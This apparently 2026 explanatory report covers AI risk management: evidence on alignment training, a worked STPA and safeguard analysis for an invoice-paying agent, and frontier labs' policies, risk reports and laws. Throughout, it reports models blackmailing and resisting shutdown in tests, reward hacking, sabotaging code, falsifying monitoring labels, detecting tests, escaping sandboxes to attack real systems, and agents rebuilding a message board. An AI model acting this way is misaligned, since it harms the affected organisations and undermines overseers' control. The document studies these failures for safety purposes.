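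Training on imitations of the test scenarios was less useful than it appeared from the scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained this way, had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations very different from those in its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained this way.

Training can reduce the tendency, but people disagree, even within Anthropic, about how far the improvement reaches. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Events since May support this more cautious view. Anthropic has used its improved methods on every model since Opus 4.5, yet Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 still entered real organisations' systems. In July, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* described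 models from several developers sabotaging code, assisting fraud and falsifying the labels used to monitor AI.

Kutasov and colleagues warned that their methods would not stop a model from learning to reward hack if its tasks encouraged this. In a later study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods reduced all ten, and the gains carried over to a new benchmark and to models up to 4.7 times as large. But these gains may have a similar limit. Anthropic notes that nobody checked whether they survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, the kind of training in which Højmark and colleagues saw reward-seeking grow.

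The experiments support the weaker claim about intrinsic risk, that it is present by default but changes in training can reduce it. They don't support the claim that every possible AI carries this risk, since the same tendency ranged from very common to undetectable depending on the model. They also provide little evidence about risks from complexity, because nearly all of them examined one model at a time. They do count against the view that harm comes only from use, because although instructions often had a large effect, the size of that effect depended on the model's earlier training.

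### When models recognise a test

All these rates come from artificial scenarios, and models often detect this. In the shutdown experiment, Google DeepMind's researchers found that in 33% of the runs in which Gemini failed to comply immediately, its written reasoning mentioned that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle. The figure was 89% among the failures in which the model had been told to comply.

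This can distort the results in either direction. A model that takes a scenario for a game or a story may do things it would not do to real people, which would make the blackmail and shutdown figures too high. A model that suspects it is being tested for safety may behave better than usual. Højmark and colleagues found examples of this when they stated the grader's preference in the prompt. One model decided to side with users because it expected graders to reward that, and another identified the stated preference as a trap. They used invented documents partly to avoid this problem, but they doubt that the method will keep working if future models can tell that someone has planted a belief.

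The blackmail test is well known, which makes the problem worse, because a model trained on recent text may have read about it. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this by experimenting mainly on Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the scenario, but this won't work for new models.

Reading a model's reasoning helps only if its suspicions appear there. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8 contained internal signs that the model was attending to a grader, even though neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned one. Lindsey adds that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

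Comparisons are more trustworthy than single rates, but comparing two versions of a model can still mislead if the newer one is better at detecting tests. A score of zero on the blackmail scenario could mean either that the model has lost the tendency to blackmail or that it recognised the scenario as a test.

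## How a risk management plan is built

Researchers haven't settled what a perfect test score means, but a company that wants to use an AI agent still has to decide what the agent may do, how much harm would be acceptable and who can switch it off. A risk management plan sets out these decisions, the reasons for them and who is responsible for them.

Most of the method is older than AI. ISO 31000, from the International Organization for Standardization, gives guidelines that any organisation can apply to any kind of risk. The current edition dates from 2018, and ISO is drafting a third. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), a voluntary guide from the US standards agency, is specific to AI and sorts the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST is revising it, and the White House has told the agency to remove references to misinformation,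 climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI as a whole, including its staff's expertise and whether it acts as a developer, supplier or customer.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that existing AI standards mainly address systems built for a narrow purpose. These standards fit general-purpose models badly, partly because a company that adapts somebody else's model is both a customer and a producer. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) applies practices from aviation and nuclear power to the most capable models. These documents divide the work differently, but a complete plan has roughly ten steps.

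| Step | What it produces | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Set the scope | A description of the system and its uses, with a named owner | Senior management |
| List hazards | A risk register | The owner, with staff and outside experts |
| Model the harm | Scenarios that lead from each hazard to a loss | Safety and security specialists |
| Fix the acceptable level of risk | A limit, preferably a number | A regulator if there is one, otherwise the board |
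| Measure capability and tendency | Test results | Testers who did not build the system |
| Choose safeguards | A list of safeguards, each with a target | The owner |
| Judge residual risk | An estimate to compare with the limit | The owner, subject to independent review |
| Decide | A written approval, with conditions, or a refusal | Senior management, overseen by the board |
| Monitor | Logs, alerts and regular audits | The owner and the auditors |
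| Respond and revise | Incident reports and a new version of the plan | A team with authority to stop the system |

Suppose a manufacturer wants an AI agent to read invoices, match them to orders and pay suppliers, a total of 100,000 tasks a year. All figures for this company are illustrative.

### Scope, owner and register

The manufacturer first writes down what the agent is for (paying existing suppliers for goods that have arrived) and what it is not for, such as paying salaries. It also has to consider foreseeable misuse, such as an employee submitting invoices from a company that doesn't exist. The plan should also cover the supplier database, the bank connection and the clerks who approve payments, because they all affect whether money goes to the right place. A common mistake is to cover only the model. Ziosi and colleagues note that there is no standard way to list such dependencies,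 so risks can be missed where one company's software connects to another's.

Each risk also needs an owner, a senior manager who is personally responsible for it. Because the owner is under pressure to meet deadlines, Campos and colleagues propose that a different executive, often called a chief risk officer, advise and challenge the owner without making the decision. At the manufacturer, the finance director could own the payment risk. The plan should name somebody who can halt the agent at once without asking the finance director.

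Plans often leave out that last role. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues used public documents to reconstruct how a typical leading AI developer oversees its own agents. They could identify someone with authority to expand an agent's use but no one with authority to restrict it. The companies may have such a person, but outsiders can't check.

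The owner then collects hazards from published lists, past incidents, interviews with staff and open-ended attempts to make the system misbehave. Incident databases are a useful start, but they rely mostly on voluntary reports, so they over-represent incidents that attracted publicity. The results go into a risk register, which lists each risk's owner, its level before and after safeguards, the indicators to watch and the next actions. A register does little good if nobody senior reads it. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft NIST guide, recommends combining the registers from each part of an organisation into one risk profile for its leaders.

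### Finding hazards when nothing is broken

Traditional methods of modelling harm look for parts that might fail. A fault tree, for example, starts from an accident and works backwards through the failures that could have caused it. But some accidents involve no failed part. *A new approach to software safety using STPA* (Thomas, 2017) describes an Airbus A320 whose software blocked the thrust reversers, which help a plane slow down, until there were at least 6.3 tons of weight on each main landing-gear strut and the wheels were turning at 72 knots or more. These conditions were meant to show that the plane had landed. During one unusual landing, the reversers did not deploy for nine seconds, and the pilots could not override the software. The plane ran off the runway and caught fire.

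System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) looks for accidents of this kind. Leveson's *STPA Handbook* explains that it covers unsafe interactions between components as well as component failures. An STPA of the manufacturer has four steps.

1. **State the losses and hazards.** The loss is money paid to somebody the company doesn't owe. In STPA a hazard is a state of the system that could lead to a loss, such as a payment leaving before anyone has confirmed the debt.
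2. **Draw who controls what.** The finance director sets limits for the agent, the agent sends instructions to the bank, and a fraud monitor can freeze payments. Commands go down the diagram and information about their effects comes back up.
3. **Ask how each command could be unsafe.** *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) lists the possibilities: the command may be absent, incorrect, mistimed or out of sequence, or may last too long or end too early.
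4. **Work out why that might happen**, change the design and repeat the analysis.

Here is the third step for the monitor's power to freeze payments.

| Unsafe use of the freeze | Possible result |
|---|---|
| The monitor doesn't freeze payments | It checks payments one at a time, so it misses a fraud split into five small ones |
| It freezes them without good reason | Suppliers go unpaid and stop delivering |
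| It freezes them too late | The bank has already sent the money |
| It lifts the freeze too early | The fraudulent payment is still in the queue and goes out |

The late freeze is the most instructive because it can happen even when the agent, the monitor and the bank all work as designed. Suppose the monitor reads the agent's logs every 30 minutes, while the bank completes a transfer in seconds. The money will be gone by the time the monitor detects the transfer, and a more accurate monitor wouldn't help. The manufacturer could instead hold any payment to a new or changed bank account for a day, then repeat the analysis to see whether the delay creates new problems.

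Carlucci and colleagues found the same kind of flaw when they applied STPA to a coding agent inside an AI company. The order to shut the agent down could arrive after the agent had done harm, because the signal reached the safety staff late or their approval procedure took too long. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) also concluded that STPA can find causes that less structured analysis may miss.

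STPA's main limitation is that it lists possible problems without estimating how likely each one is. Different analysts would also draw different diagrams and get different lists. Carlucci and colleagues had only public documents, so they can't say whether the problems they found occur in any actual company.

### An acceptable level of risk before testing

American aviation regulators limit failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely to one per billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those levels, the operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

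Nobody has set such a limit for the manufacturer's agent, so the company's board has to choose one. It decides to accept an average of one harmful payment in 20 years, or 0.05 a year. The board should set the limit before it sees any test results. Otherwise managers who have already paid for the agent will be tempted to accept whatever risk it turns out to have.

Campos and colleagues turn a limit into two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator measures how dangerous the system is, and a key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work. For the manufacturer, the first could be the number of harmful attempts a year, *A*, and the second the fraction that gets past every safeguard, *m*. The plan meets the limit if *A* × *m* is at most 0.05. With 10 attempts a year, the safeguards can miss 0.5% of them. If a new model makes 20 attempts a year, they can miss only 0.25%, and the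 company has to wait if it can't reach that figure.

AI developers more often set capability thresholds, which require stronger safeguards once a model can do a particular dangerous thing. These thresholds are easier to test, but they give little indication of how likely or severe the harm would be. Another approach is to compare a new model's risk with that of an earlier one, but this can hide a steady rise. If five successive models are each 20% riskier than the last, each increase looks modest, but together they multiply the risk by about 2.5.

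### Measuring a model that has no operating record

Engineers check whether a plane meets the aviation limit by combining the failure rates of its parts, such as valves and pumps, in a fault tree. They know these rates from the parts' long service. Testing the limit directly would require flying a plane for a billion hours, which would take 114,155 years. Nuclear engineers use much the same method.

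This approach is hard to apply to a new AI model. Carlucci and colleagues argue that no stage of the calculation works for loss of control. There is no accepted way to divide the path to disaster into steps with known probabilities, no catastrophe has occurred to count, and tests of models' tendencies are still immature. One model's record may also be a poor guide to its successor, or to the same model with different instructions and tools.

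Even a long record of trouble-free use may not show that an agent is safe enough. If *n* independent tasks pass without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. The board's limit of 0.05 harmful payments a year is one in every two million tasks. To show by experience alone that the agent meets this limit, the manufacturer would need six million tasks without a harmful payment, which would take 60 years.

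Measuring the attempts and the safeguards separately is more practical. If the agent makes one harmful attempt per 10,000 tasks, a trial of 1,000 tasks has a 90% chance of showing none, so the manufacturer needs a much bigger trial. In 100,000 simulated tasks it might see 10 attempts, though the true average for that many tasks could be from about 5 to 18.

Testers should look at capability as well as tendency. They might test capability by telling the agent to change a supplier's bank details, and tendency by measuring how often it does so unprompted. Ziosi and colleagues warn that testers can underestimate capability by giving a model less computing power, fewer attempts or worse tools than it will have in use. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) advises testing under conditions similar to those of real use and documenting any risk that cannot be measured. Without that record, readers can easily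 mistake a blank entry for a good result.

### Three safeguards with a shared weakness

Safety engineers rank safeguards by how dependable they are. The best option is a design that removes the danger, such as a machine with no blade. Guards and protective devices come second because they can fail, and warnings and instructions come last because people can ignore them.

Changes inside an AI model are often not dependable enough to count as safe design. Ziosi and colleagues report that users can often recover abilities that developers have tried to make a model unlearn, and that filtering the training data works better against complex technical knowledge than against simpler tendencies such as toxicity. The manufacturer will do better to restrict what the agent can reach. If the bank connection accepts only payments to existing suppliers, the agent can't pay a stranger, whatever its training.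 These restrictions also need careful testing. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, tells developers to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in their security.

The manufacturer also puts three checks on every payment. Software compares the account number on the invoice with the supplier database, a second AI model reviews the payment, and a clerk approves it. A harmful attempt is any task that would send money to the wrong place if nothing stopped it, whether because of a forged invoice, a misreading or a shortcut. If one task in 10,000 is a harmful attempt, there are 10 a year.

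If each check misses 10% of attempts and the misses are independent, all three will miss the same attempt one time in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). That lets through an average of 0.01 harmful payments a year, or one a century, which is well within the board's limit.

But the reviewing model and the clerk also use the supplier database. If somebody has changed an account number there, a forged invoice will match it and pass every check. Suppose this happens in 5% of attempts, and each check still misses 10% overall. In the other 95% of attempts, each check misses about 5.3%, so all three together miss very few. The total is now

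10 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³) ≈ 0.5 harmful payments a year.

That is one every two years, about 50 times as many as before and 10 times the limit. Almost all of them come from the shared weakness.

Testing each check alone would not reveal the weakness, because each one misses 10% of attempts whether or not the weakness exists. The testers have to run the same simulated attempts through all three. Out of 200 attempts, about 10 would get past all three checks if the weakness exists, and probably none if it doesn't. But this works only if the testers think to include some altered database entries.

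A fourth check that used the same database would hardly help. The manufacturer could instead phone the supplier on a number from the original contract. If these calls also miss 10% of attempts, independently of the other checks, harmful payments would fall to about 0.05 a year, which is right at the limit. Requiring two people to approve any change to the database would address the cause of the shared failures. If that cut those failures from 5% of attempts to 1%, and the company kept making the calls, about 0.01 harmful payments a year would get through.

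Safeguards can share weaknesses in less obvious ways. If an agent and its reviewer are copies of the same model, both may misread an invoice in the same way. In the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, the reviewing model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was assessing. Human reviewers can have a similar problem. Carlucci and colleagues point out that someone who reads an agent's explanation first will tend to confirm it instead of judging the work independently, even with plenty of time.

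### The safety case and the decision

The estimate of residual risk is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it. A safety case sets these out as a structured argument so that others can challenge them. The manufacturer's main claim might be that for the next year, with this model and these permissions, the agent will cause an average of no more than 0.05 harmful payments a year. This claim rests on three smaller ones.

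- **There will be about 10 harmful attempts a year.** The evidence is the trial of 100,000 simulated tasks. A reviewer could object that the result is also compatible with 18 attempts, that real fraudsters adapt, or that the model recognised the trial as a test.
- **No more than 0.5% of attempts will get past all the checks.** To be 95% confident of this, the manufacturer needs about 600 simulated attempts without a single miss. The obvious objection is that the simulated attempts may be easier to catch than real ones.
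- **Conditions will stay as they were in the tests.** The evidence might be a contract that fixes the version of the model and a record of every change to its permissions. This claim fails as soon as the supplier updates the model.

Laying out the argument this way shows the manufacturer what to do next. For instance, if 18 attempts a year are plausible, the checks must miss no more than about 0.28% of them.

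The people who write a safety case usually want to conclude that the system is safe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol plane caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The plane had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that a widespread assumption had undermined it. People assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for decades. An independent reviewer who gets credit for finding mistakes is some protection against this bias.

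Ziosi and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about safety cases. Engineers developed the method for mature technologies, and it is less useful when risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model. A safety case can't rule out a hazard that nobody has thought of, so a well-organised one may create false confidence. This objection is stronger for a general-purpose model with millions of users than for an agent that does one job in an accounts department.

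Senior managers then decide how to respond to each risk. In NIST's framework, they can reduce, transfer, avoid or accept it, and they should also consider alternatives that don't use AI. The manufacturer could buy insurance, but this would only move the cost to somebody else, and a supplier could still go unpaid. It could also begin with payments below $1,000. The managers must also consider all the risks together. No agreed method exists for adding a risk of fraud to a risk to employees' privacy, for example, so they should record how they weighed them.

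### Monitoring, incidents and revision

An approved plan can become unsafe without anyone making a bad decision. Carlucci and colleagues describe how safeguards can weaken together under the same pressures. Staff grant exceptions to save time and switch off alerts that have never caught anything, and the number of payments grows without more clerks to handle them. Each change looks reasonable, but together they remove the overlap between the checks. A new model can also create a sudden gap in monitoring, because the monitor's settings still suit the old one.

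The manufacturer should therefore track the state of its safeguards as well as its losses. Useful figures include the number and age of exceptions, the time between an alert and someone acting on it, and the number of payments per clerk. The manufacturer could also add simulated fraudulent invoices to the clerk's queue and count how many the clerk catches.

News from outside the company should also prompt a review. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) proposes seven warning signs, including deception and unauthorised acquisition of resources, and a scale from 0 to 5. At level 1 the signs appear only in research, at level 2 there are isolated incidents in real use, and at level 5 the means of control have broken down. The scale is too broad for a single company to use in deciding when to stop its agent, but a report that the same model has misbehaved elsewhere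 is a good reason to repeat the tests.

When something goes wrong, the response team has to stop the harm without stopping everything else. Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) warns that organisations that can't tell how far an incident extends may shut down far more than necessary. If the manufacturer can tell from its logs which payments the agent touched, it can freeze those and still pay its staff.

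The three US agencies ask developers to define and record near misses as well as incidents. They also advise against resuming an agent's work until someone has verified and strengthened its containment. OpenAI's experience in July shows why. Its agents rebuilt their message board within a day after testing resumed.

The agencies define a control incident as a significant action that nobody instructed the agent to take and that breaches the operator's limits, such as an unauthorised financial transaction. A payment prompted by hidden text in a forged invoice would not count, because an attacker gave the instruction. The manufacturer loses the money either way, so its log should include both kinds of event and the cause of each. It should then return to the register and revise the scenarios, the figures or the limit on the agent's work.

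### How the plan changes with the view taken

Someone who sees AI as a neutral tool will expect most harmful attempts to start with people, such as criminals who forge invoices or employees who invent suppliers. On this view, the AI should draft payments and leave a person to send them. The manufacturer would spend its money on identity checks, training, and controls that stop anyone from both adding a supplier and approving a payment to it. It would do little to look for attempts that no person started.

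If the main concern is that AI is an agent, the plan starts from its permissions. Testers identify the worst the agent could do with its current access, however unlikely. If the agent can make payments, a cap of, for example, $50,000 a day limits the loss even if every other check fails. Staff also have to be able to stop the agent without its cooperation, and before the bank completes a payment.

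Someone who sees the agent as an optimiser would consider its objective the main hazard. Suppose the manufacturer tries many versions of the agent and keeps whichever pays the most invoices on time. A version could score highest by paying doubtful invoices instead of querying them, or by splitting a $24,000 invoice into three payments to stay below a $10,000 approval limit. This could happen even if nobody forges anything and the agent has no more access than it needs. The remedy is to penalise wrong payments and reward justified queries in the score, and to keep checking whatever the score still leaves out.

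The earlier calculation assumed that the agent tries only once in each case, but an agent that treats a refusal as an obstacle may try again in another way. If each of 10 tries has an independent 5% chance of getting past the three original checks, there is a 40% chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.95¹⁰). With 10 such cases a year, about four harmful payments get through instead of 0.5. The manufacturer should therefore suspend a task after the first refusal. It should also give the agent an approved way to report that it can't finish, which is what made Anthropic's research model stop.

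The manufacturer can start without settling on one view. It can use its log to check whether each attempt began with a person, access the agent didn't need, or pressure to meet a target, and then move money to the safeguards that address those causes. But with only about 10 attempts a year, it may need several years of records, or records from other companies, to see a clear pattern.

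## The plans that exist and how they have performed

The companies that train the most capable models also publish risk management plans. Anthropic released the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. There are now about three years of promises to compare with results.

All three plans use capability thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. How well the plans work depends heavily on what happens if those safeguards aren't ready in time, and on who has the power to go ahead without them.

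### Thresholds and escape clauses

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its plan, which had promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, separates the company's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally" because, if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

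| What triggers action | What Anthropic plans to do |
|---|---|
| AI could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a known type of chemical or biological weapon | Keep its present filters, access controls and security, or improve them |
| AI could replace the few leading specialists needed to create a new weapon of this kind | Extend protections at least as strong to more uses, and advise policymakers on early detection |
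| AI has enough access and trust to commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely | Report on its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk |
| AI could replace Anthropic's researchers, or doubles the pace of AI progress | Log all critical development work, have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or models, and complete ambitious security projects |

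The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk is acceptable. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the directors. The board and the Trust must approve the decision only if it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' AI creates much of the danger anyway.

Anthropic still commits itself to delay if it has a clear lead in developing a highly capable model, or if it has strong evidence that all its closest competitors have contained catastrophic risk, in which case it must at least match them. Neither condition would hold in a close race where nobody can check anyone else's safeguards.

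The AI-safety advocate Nathan Calvin gives the loss of the old promise as one of his reasons for doubting Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces the reply from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who defended the change as necessary for flexibility and listed sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* is more sympathetic, arguing that it is better to admit one's limits than to leave a promise in place that one won't honour. It also raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own plans. I think GovAI is right about honesty, but the old promise would have been most useful in the same situation that led Anthropic to drop it.

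OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model with "High" ability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" ability needs them during development too. A staff group reviews the evidence, senior managers decide, and a committee of the board can overrule them. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model above "medium risk". The company may now relax its requirements if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous system without similar safeguards, provided it announces this and keeps its own protections stronger than the competitor's.

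OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the new rules set stronger requirements for what counts as sufficiently reducing a risk. A critical review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the attention to misaligned models inside the company. But it objected that the framework is a weak commitment because the sections on safeguards mostly don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

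Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, now in its third version (September 2025), sets "critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research. The company designs its tests to give a warning before a model reaches one of these levels. Staff then have to make a safety case before release and, for advanced AI research abilities, also before large-scale use inside the company. In the February 2025 revision, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of these measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. All three companies' plans therefore allow them to do less if their competitors do less.

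### A better-behaved model with more risk

Anthropic's risk reports make it easiest to see how a company applied its rules and what it found. In April 2026, the company assessed Claude Mythos Preview, a model that its staff used heavily and that it offered to only a few customers. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) concludes that Mythos Preview was apparently the best-aligned model the company had released, and that the overall risk was "very low, but higher than for previous models".

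This is less contradictory than it sounds because, as in the invoice example, Anthropic estimates attempts at harm separately from their chance of success. Suppose an old model attempts harm in two of every million tasks and a new one in one. If staff give the new model five times as many tasks to do unsupervised, and its greater skill makes each attempt twice as likely to succeed, the expected number of successful attempts is five times as high (½ × 5 × 2). These figures are invented, but Mythos Preview did work with more autonomy than earlier models and was better at getting round restrictions.

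Part of the case for low risk was that earlier models had shown no sign of hidden goals despite months of wide use, so a successor built in a similar way probably had none. Anthropic gave this argument less weight than before because the jump in ability was unusually large. It also acknowledged that a model could in principle avoid acting on hidden goals until it could do so unnoticed, in which case a clean record would be weak evidence that it had none.

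Anthropic also searched its training tasks for any that might reward the pursuit of power. None scored highly, and a manual check of the highest-scoring ones found nothing worrying. The company had made mistakes in training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It didn't think these mistakes were dangerous in this model, but it wrote that the same standard of rigour would not be good enough for more capable models.

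Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the models that followed. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report's security content, the report runs to 186 pages and raises the rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Its argument is a safety case with eight main claims. One is that the models are unlikely to be good at doing harm secretly, and another is that severe hidden misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely. If a model did have such misalignment, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

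Anthropic also had Claude review the argument, though Claude may share the faults of the models under review.

The report openly discloses failures, several of which Mowshowitz (2026) lists in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic had exposed models' written reasoning to grading during training, which may teach them to hide what they are thinking. It had also trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour in a production run, and had let some agents use sensitive resources without monitoring or restrictions. The company also found an eleven-month gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse. Outsiders would probably not have learned of most of these failures without the report, but it is worrying that the filter gap went unnoticed for so long.

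### METR's review in October

In October, Jurkovic and colleagues at METR reviewed the misalignment section of the internal version of Anthropic's report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on the safeguards and alignment training.

They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

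The limited abilities of current models are a poor basis for confidence about later ones, because developers are working hardest to increase those abilities. Unless safeguards and training improve as fast as abilities do, the same argument will support a weaker conclusion for each new model.

### When AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers this problem. The company considers the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers for no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if the company observes or expects AI progress twice as fast as progress without significant help from AI, provided that AI research tools plausibly account for much of the increase and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

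Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. If better hardware and methods normally multiply a model's effective computing power by 9 in a year, doubling the rate would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9) in a year, rather than 18.

Anthropic reworded the threshold in April and again in July, and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". The July change excludes cases in which AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down enough to keep the overall rate flat.

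In August, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it.

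Anthropic's warnings to investors changed quickly. In a securities filing on 26 October, it warned that it might recognise a significant acceleration only after it had happened. A week later it added that this had already occurred. On 9 November, it wrote that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model, did not appear to meet the threshold by itself. The next day it stated that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the first concerns a single model and the second the company's direction.

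Using expectations makes sense because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them, but it also makes the decision harder for outsiders to judge. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because of AI. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including forecasts for future models, to avoid helping other developers speed up.

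Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to the logging, security work and reports in its plan, and to outside review of those reports. It doesn't by itself require the company to slow down, because its promises to delay depend on what competitors do. In the November filing, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications".

### What testing missed and what changed afterwards

Tests before release gave little warning of the summer's break-ins. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The tasks could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, though METR judged that it probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. The tests measured the model's abilities but did not check whether it would stay within its instructions. By early August, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had both disclosed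 that Mythos 5 had acted against real systems.

Anthropic had already described both tendencies, biased reasoning and recklessness, in documents about earlier models, and it warned in its April report that Mythos Preview sometimes took worrying steps to get round obstacles. But it did not foresee that the tests themselves could cause harm. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that its monitoring had neglected evaluations, especially those run by outside companies, and that it had mostly checked samples of the records afterwards. In the cases it disclosed in July, safety depended almost entirely on one safeguard, the correct configuration of the test environment.

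A check just before release would not have covered the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never meant to release that model.

Anthropic paused its cybersecurity tests and the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning while it added protections. A new monitor now blocks an agent's attempt to escape a test environment before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asked its outside testers to follow several new practices:

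- Tests run without internet access by default. Before they begin, the model itself tries to break out, under close supervision and with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.
- Testers confirm that each task has a solution, because agents facing an impossible one tend to look for other ways to finish.
- Prompts state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet"), not as facts about the test that may turn out to be false.
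- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends the exercise if the model goes beyond its permitted targets.

These changes are sensible, and each responds to something that went wrong in the summer. Most are ordinary precautions that the companies could have taken earlier.

Anthropic had already tried to fix the training. In February it discarded three days of training for Mythos Preview after the model began writing notes to an imagined reviewer and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward for honesty. In April it stopped changing its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them as faulty. But human reviewers dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

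Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training environments that allowed cheating, to see what effect they would have. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems. It also gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. None of the ordinary models behaved as badly. Anthropic suspects that its clean-up prevented worse incidents and that the faults it missed contributed to those that happened. It doesn't claim that cheating in training was the only cause.

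It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in the spring, and had set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. OpenAI also strengthened its monitoring. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) notes that both companies reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety.

### The laws behind the plans

Until recently, almost everything in these plans was optional. Anthropic (2026) still called its policy a "voluntary framework" when it announced the February version. Legislators in Europe, California and New York have since made some of the promised measures legally required.

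| Law | Who it covers | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Companies offering such models in the EU, with extra duties generally above 10²⁵ training operations | 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice, depending on the harm | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
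| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of the most capable models | 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |

The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine providers until August 2026. Every provider must document its model and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also test them, protect them against theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

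The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, while Meta refused. Under the Code, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Signatories also need independent evaluators, with some exceptions. It is less clear how the rules apply to a research model that a company never puts on the market, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

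California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new model, and send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, and only the state's attorney general can seek penalties.

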